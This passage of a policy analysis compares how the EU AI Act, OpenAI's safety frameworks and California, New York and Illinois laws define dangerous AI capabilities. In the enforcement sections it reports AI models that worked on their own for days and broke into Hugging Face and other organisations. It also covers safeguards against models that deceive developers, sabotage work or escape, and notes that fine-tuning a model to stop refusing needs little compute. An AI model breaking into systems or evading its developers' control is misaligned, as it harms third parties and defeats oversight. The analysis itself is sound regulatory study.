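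The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists what to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as its cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
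- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria do not depend on a model's ability. A mediocre model could qualify if much of European business relied on it, which fits the word "systemic" better than the idea of a dangerous capability.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The alert does not change the model's legal status unless the Commission acts on it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, but must give new reasons each time.

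### Three models near the line

Training compute for a large language model of the standard design is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Suppose three companies each have a model on the EU market.

| Model | Compute | Status | Duties of its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 300 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | General-purpose | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
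| B: 400 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | General-purpose, presumed to pose systemic risk | All of the above, plus notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack |
| C: model B, fine-tuned by another company on 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> added | A modified version of B | None as a model provider; B's provider remains responsible for B |

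Models A and B would probably perform much alike, yet only B's developer has to look for ways its model could cause a catastrophe. With a 30 percent margin of error, A's true training compute might even be 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If both models were released free under an open-source licence, only A's developer would be exempt from the documentation duties, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk.

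Under the Commission's one-third rule, C's developer has no duties. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For model B, that threshold is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 1.7 trillion tokens of further training. A company that exceeded it would take on every duty in B's row. A company that doesn't know B's compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations as the threshold instead.

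The rule keeps thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes from being treated as providers, and the Commission expects few modifications for now to reach the limit of a third of the original model's training compute. But the Commission's principle is that a modifier should become a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Compute is a poor guide to changes in systemic risk, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the limit.

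A model just below the threshold could also cross it through modification without any company clearly being responsible. If another company used 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to improve model A, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, enough for the presumption. The modification's compute would equal only 22 percent of A's original compute, so on a literal reading the modifier would not be a provider, and A's developer would not have done the modification. The Commission could still close this gap, since it promises to assess each case individually.

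### Where 10<sup>25</sup> came from, and how many models exceed it

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments settled on those rules and the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the final talks of late 2023. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 was then one of very few models above it. The Act explains why compute is a reasonable measure but gives no calculation that leads to 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to capture the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing.

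The number of models has grown a good deal since then. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. A month later, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026) relayed a count of more than 30 from the research group Epoch AI. That figure is second-hand, and outside trackers have to estimate the compute of many models because their developers don't publish it. The count may also include models that the Act doesn't cover because they never reached the European market.

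The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act itself. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), in February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks that could wait. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

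Part of the difficulty is that the Act gives the Commission reasons both to raise the compute threshold and to lower it. The threshold should reflect the state of the art, which is a reason to raise it, since the newest models use far more compute than those of 2023. The Commission should also take account of better algorithms, and because these let developers reach the abilities of 2023 with much less compute, they are a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether the purpose is to watch the leading models or every model above a certain level of danger. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first purpose. Anyone mainly worried about biological weapons has more reason to favour the second, because a terrorist could use any model that is good enough, even if better ones exist.

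### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The strongest practical argument for a compute threshold is that a regulator can learn about a model before it exists, when nobody can yet test what it does. A company can work out the model's training compute from its plans, either with the formula above or by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they run, their speed and how fully the company uses them. Compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which the Commission considers easier than setting separate limits for each. A threshold based on test scores would need agreed tests, and a developer could influence the result by how much effort it put into drawing out the model's capabilities.

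The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It considered compute the most suitable approach when it wrote the guidelines, but left open the possibility of using benchmarks in future.

The most obvious problem with the threshold is that algorithms become more efficient. If they kept improving at Anthropic's estimated rate, a factor of 2.8 a year, the gain from late 2023 to late 2026 would be 2.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 22. A developer could then match a 2023 model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using roughly 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The extrapolation is rough, but even at a much slower rate, many models with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023 would fall outside the presumption.

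Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute it used to generate private training data, including data it discarded, but not the compute used to train the larger model. The small model could therefore gain much of the ability of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations while its own total stayed under 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and it lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models. A company's distilled version of its own covered model might therefore remain covered, but this reasoning would not extend to a version distilled by a competitor.

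The threshold counts compute used before release and excludes compute at the time of use, but a model can often solve harder problems if its user pays for it to work longer. Two customers could therefore get quite different levels of hacking ability from one model, even though its training compute is the same for both.

The threshold can still help find models that deserve a closer look. If it captures a large, harmless model, the error is fairly easy to correct, because the provider has every reason to rebut the presumption. But the provider of a small, dangerous model that falls below the threshold has no reason to come forward, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice the model first. The Act's protection against such models therefore depends heavily on the AI Office's ability to test them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the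 staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides the details. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, independent experts led the drafting, took comments from companies, civil society groups and governments, and submitted the final text to the Commission on 10 July 2025.

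The experts narrowed the list of harms as they went. Their first draft, in November 2024, named six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final Code has four "specified" systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
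- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the provider judges whether its model poses any. This discretion matters most for discrimination, a harm that European law already treats as serious and that people experience today, because a provider can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it. Civil society groups objected to this change during the drafting. The argument for it is that discrimination usually depends on how a particular employer or bank uses a model, which other parts of the Act address, and that it is not obviously "specific" to the most advanced models.

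Signing the Code is voluntary. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may count their adherence in their favour when it sets a fine.

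The Code specifies which risks providers must examine, but each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The provider defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and must include at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It also writes and applies the criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies made similar voluntary promises at Seoul, but a regulator can now ask for their reasoning, test the model and impose a penalty.

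Providers also largely decide how to assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must allocate four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The Code requires the provider to fund these roles properly, but the provider chooses who fills them.

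### Manipulation returns to OpenAI's list

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with the Code and with a Californian law. The framework covers different dangers from the company's voluntary policy, which remains in place. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called that policy "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Danger | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
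|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High and Critical levels | Three tiers, the top two closely matching High and Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | Three tiers, the top two closely matching High and Critical |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, but still under study |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement tracked; autonomy and evasion of safeguards under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
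| Manipulation | Not listed | Listed, without described tiers |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's own criteria. It now lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including the use of a model for influence operations, election interference or other coordinated campaigns to distort public opinion. But OpenAI still argues that monitoring a model after release addresses the problem better than testing it beforehand, and describes its approach to assessing manipulation as exploratory.

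The Code put manipulation back on the list of risks, but this has not yet led to a defined level of persuasive ability that would delay a release. Because the Code calls for measurable tiers for each specified risk, the AI Office has grounds to press for them. OpenAI may already have given regulators more than it has published, since the public document only summarizes the framework it maintains for the Code. OpenAI also makes a fair point that propaganda's success depends on the audience and the channel as well as the model, and that a laboratory test captures little of this.

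The new framework also defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower figure than the Preparedness Framework uses. OpenAI kept almost the same wording for the top two cyber tiers, so a model has to be just as good at hacking to reach them, even though a lower figure for harm would seem to call for lower thresholds. Either the old thresholds were already strict enough to prevent the smaller harms, or OpenAI widened its definition of harm without considering how that affected its thresholds. The document does not contain the risk estimates needed to tell which is true.

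OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly from test results and partly through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it reviews the risk tiers and considers whether its safeguards are sufficient for the scale and probability of the harm. It promises safety margins and a written justification that includes the conditions under which it would no longer hold. It also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when it could not rule this out, though this is an example of past practice and not a rule. OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical on those grounds that August.

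In the EU, the provider of OpenAI's models is its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, so the AI Office has a company inside the EU to deal with. The subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk under the framework. It is less clear how much influence the board has over training decisions made in California. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides.

### Enforcement since August 2026

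The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

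The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, saw the requests as a sign that a previously cooperative regulator now expected companies to have prepared.

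OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened less than two weeks before the new powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

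By mid-October the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Its requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

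Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents. The dispute is about the first of the three definitions. A model still in research or prototyping is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act until it reaches the market, no matter how capable it is. OpenAI says the strongest model in the Hugging Face break-in was such a prototype, so on a strict reading the Act did not cover it, despite its greater hacking ability.

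There are good arguments for a broader reading. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. They also treat a model's development, sale and use as a single lifecycle, so a provider could have duties that cover the testing of a model it already sells in Europe. The Commission also considers serious cyberattacks related to a model to be incidents that the provider must report. But these arguments are stronger for commercial models than for a prototype that a company used in one experiment and then switched off.

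On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings before the end of the month.

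## California, New York and Illinois: laws that enforce a company's own definitions

California law requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The state decides which developers must write a framework and which catastrophes the framework must address. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, and the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't keep to them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027.

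### The bill that Newsom vetoed

California nearly adopted a stricter arrangement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, but they could not have released a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A court could therefore have ruled against a developer that had fully followed its own protocol.

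State officials would also have had some power over the definitions, because they could have updated the compute threshold by regulation. A board would have had to approve regulations before they took effect, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that the bill would have imposed strict rules on large models even for routine work but missed small, specialised models that could be just as dangerous, leaving the public with a "false sense of security".

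He was right about small models, for the same reasons that the EU's compute threshold is a rough guide. His point about use is weaker for the harms in SB 1047. A terrorist could get help with a weapon from a chatbot that its developer sells for office work, so the danger depends on what the model can do rather than the market for it. His point is much stronger for a biased hiring decision or a wrong diagnosis, where the employer or hospital controls how the model is used. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Howell (2026) similarly argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that frontier developers can't do the job alone.

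After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published the following June. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then put the findings into a new bill, SB 53 (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

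SB 53 still selects models by size. It kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and replaced the cost of training with the developer's revenue, so it doesn't resolve Newsom's objection. But it requires much less of the developers it covers, which probably mattered more.

### What the state defines in SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to write a safety framework.

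Counting affiliates' revenue stops a technology giant from escaping the law by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a company can build a very capable model before it has any revenue. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion, has no customers, and trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It must publish some basic facts when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a framework and therefore does not need to set capability thresholds. The civil penalties clause names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what the state could do if the start-up ignored its remaining duties. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged in the law that their models might eventually need rules too.

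The state also defines the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
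- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out some very large harms. If a gang closely directed a model through an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would not count under the cyber entry, because people supervised it. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $5 million each would add up to $5 billion, but no single incident would pass the limit. Election manipulation isn't on the list, though the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation.

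A developer can leave out the risk from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't argue that a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer, though Meta's "uniquely enable" wording might allow that argument.

### What the company defines

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The second is the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include security for unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company.

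SB 53 sets neither a level for those thresholds nor a test for measuring them. One developer could set its biological threshold at help that is useful to an amateur, and another at help that would be useful even to a government weapons laboratory. Both would meet the requirement to describe their thresholds, and neither threshold would need the state's approval.

California's process for revisiting definitions covers only those that determine who falls under the law. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the meaning of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to enact any change, whereas a July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The department must consider whether people outside a company could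 verify that the law covers it. The law does not apply the same standard to the company's capability thresholds, which are harder for outsiders to verify and at least as important to check.

A company can change its thresholds at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a model reached it, though the public would learn of the change and could judge the justification.

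The penalty for breaking the framework is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Only the attorney general can bring a case.

The think tank Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. That accountability is limited because a company can adopt California's definition of harm and leave its own capability thresholds almost unchanged, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows.

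### New York and Illinois

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals for frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. New York's RAISE Act followed that pattern. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

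| Law | Who has the main duties | In force | Independent audit | Who writes and updates the capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Not required | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | Not required | The developer |
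| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | Every year from 2028 | The developer |

New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

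Illinois made the largest change to the Californian model. It is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor with access to test results could catch a company that ignored its own framework. But if the auditor checks the company only against that framework, the company could pass by following a threshold set far too high to protect anyone.

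### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

An early test of SB 53 came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

The evidence was less definite than Altman's announcement. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule it out. The model was the first to reach the required scores on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests: professional capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on flawed web applications, and complete operations against a simulated network. It solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while its predecessor solved 8.

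OpenAI cautioned that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it solved none of the challenges designed to imitate realistic multi-stage attacks. Treating the model as High was therefore a precaution, and OpenAI deserves credit for it.

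The precaution triggered other requirements in the framework. For a model with High hacking ability, OpenAI requires protection against misuse before external release. It also requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to contain a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their work or tries to escape while the company's own staff are using it.

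*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by using GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It said the safeguards applied only to a model that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In the framework, this means the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

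OpenAI had explained this reading in a note near the end of the system card. The company said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High hacking ability needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its meaning in future versions.

### Which reading fits the words

The safeguards column of the framework's table states the requirement without mentioning autonomy. The condition OpenAI relied on appears in the column beside it, which describes the risk that a model able to get round OpenAI's technical controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, might prevent the company from tracking every other danger. OpenAI read the requirement in light of that risk. This is a reasonable way to work out what a drafter intended, since a safeguard has little purpose where the risk it addresses is absent.

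The Midas Project's reading stays closer to the text. A reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do would look in the column of safeguards, and would find no exception there. In a post on X that Nolan quoted, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". (Encode was one of SB 53's three sponsors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.)

A separate table in the framework complicates both sides' arguments. In the table's entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. Taken alone, this sentence applies to every High model, including the GPT-5 models that OpenAI was already treating as High in biology. But because the sentence appears under long-range autonomy, OpenAI could argue that it covers only models with that ability.

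Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted it had no robust tests for this. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a public test of work in a computer terminal, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that a weaker OpenAI model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

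The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach High by automating an entire cyber operation against a reasonably hardened target, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that can run such an operation from start to finish very nearly meets the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. Irregular's results partly support OpenAI, since they suggest the model struggled with realistic attacks. Still, OpenAI treated uncertainty about hacking as a reason to apply safeguards, but treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to.

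If the safeguards were required, OpenAI probably hadn't met the requirement. It was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It found the monitoring somewhat reassuring, since the results suggested that the model had little tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

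The Midas Project had the better reading of the sentence, though OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a framework's wording or the company's intent should prevail. When an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts often favour the customer because the insurer chose the words. SB 53 doesn't require courts to read a framework against the company that wrote it.

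Good faith might not protect OpenAI. The law makes an exception for inaccurate statements about compliance if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances, but it makes no such exception to the duty to comply with the framework. A company that sincerely misread its own policy could therefore be penalized for breaking it, even if it escaped a penalty for claiming to have followed it.

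In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office also has some power over OpenAI through the agreement that allowed the company to restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions on safety and security.

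The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which seemed to meet even OpenAI's stricter condition, and the Midas Project's founder asked Nolan "where are the safeguards now". By then OpenAI had also published its Frontier Governance Framework to show compliance with the Californian law. If the law now enforces that document, a promise made only in the older Preparedness Framework may no longer bind the company. OpenAI did not appear to have published the clearer wording by early December, ten months after promising it.

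### Whether the law rewards vague wording

Suppose two developers each have a model that can break into a well-defended company by itself. One has promised to suspend internal use of any model that completes eight of ten practice attacks. The other has promised "appropriate measures" if it judges that a model significantly increases risk. Both keep using their models with no new safeguards. Because the first developer's promise specifies a number, the attorney general could use its test log to prove a case against it. To win against the second, the attorney general would have to show what its managers believed, or that no reasonable person could have called their measures appropriate.

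The developer that made the more useful promise carries more legal risk, although the two behaved identically, so a company lawyer would have good reason to recommend the vaguer policy. The Codex dispute adds to the problem, because OpenAI could defend itself by citing the ambiguity of its own sentence.

The law is at most partly to blame for this vagueness. Company frameworks were already full of words such as "severe" and "significant" when following them was entirely voluntary. The fines are also small, so companies have little legal incentive to be vague. A public finding that a company broke its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine. That risk existed before SB 53, though a court judgment is harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint.

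SB 53 also contains some protection against empty promises. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a company's tests showed that a model could attack hardened targets on its own and the company told the public that the danger was low, a loosely worded threshold would be no defence. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The law forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a violation to the attorney general.

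These rules require honesty more than caution. A developer could comply fully by setting a very high threshold, describing it accurately and reporting that its model falls below it. The founder of the Midas Project said the minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it as needed without violating it. He meant this to embarrass OpenAI, but it is also a fair criticism of the law.

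Compliance is also hard to check. ARI, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The public part of the Codex case fit that description. A small watchdog compared a system card with the framework, and a journalist asked about the difference. The accusation would have been harder to make if OpenAI had left its note about ambiguity out of the system card.

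### The case for letting companies set the thresholds

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach as a response to uncertainty. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the technical knowledge, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the findings in later laws.

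The researchers think SB 53 is insufficient. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it learns of serious incidents and prepare for fully automated AI research. They also leave some basic questions open, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. The level of detail expected could largely determine whether companies benefit from vague frameworks, because they would gain much less by avoiding specific, testable thresholds if the state expected them.

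Several contributors have since taken jobs with organisations that have a stake in who defines a dangerous capability. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the Californian office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit their arguments, and they partly reflect how few people know the subject well.

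John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the three state laws and reaches a similar conclusion. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Anthropic's experience with biology supports his view. If a legislature had written the company's early tests into law, it would have been enforcing tests that no longer provided much useful information.

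But this is an argument for letting companies revise their thresholds, and a company can revise a precise threshold as easily as a vague one. SB 53 already lets companies make changes without approval. The state could require thresholds specific enough for independent observers to agree on whether a model had crossed them, and still let each company choose the level and update it as tests improve. The main drawback would be in areas such as biology, where no test is yet good enough to support such precision. Developers forced to give a number might choose one that was easy to measure but had little to do with the danger.

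The state faces a similar problem with its coverage terms. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that too broad a definition of "frontier" places unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. California can change its definition only through new legislation, while OpenAI can rewrite a capability threshold with its leadership's approval.

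### California reconsiders

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing and to meet stronger security requirements.

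The request exposed a gap in the state's own definitions. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in without these consequences counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face incident.

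Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He thought the safeguards might still be necessary. The $500 million revenue test would limit the effect on small companies while it stayed in place.

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office published the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposing that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", with independent testing throughout a model's development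 and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

The recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

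One proposal would let California cap recursive self-improvement, which would require the state to define a capability itself. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If lawmakers adopted that wording, the cap might not cover a laboratory where models did nearly all the research but an engineer approved each training run. The same laboratory could already have crossed Anthropic's threshold, which depends partly on the pace of progress.

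## The US executive order of 2026: a classified definition

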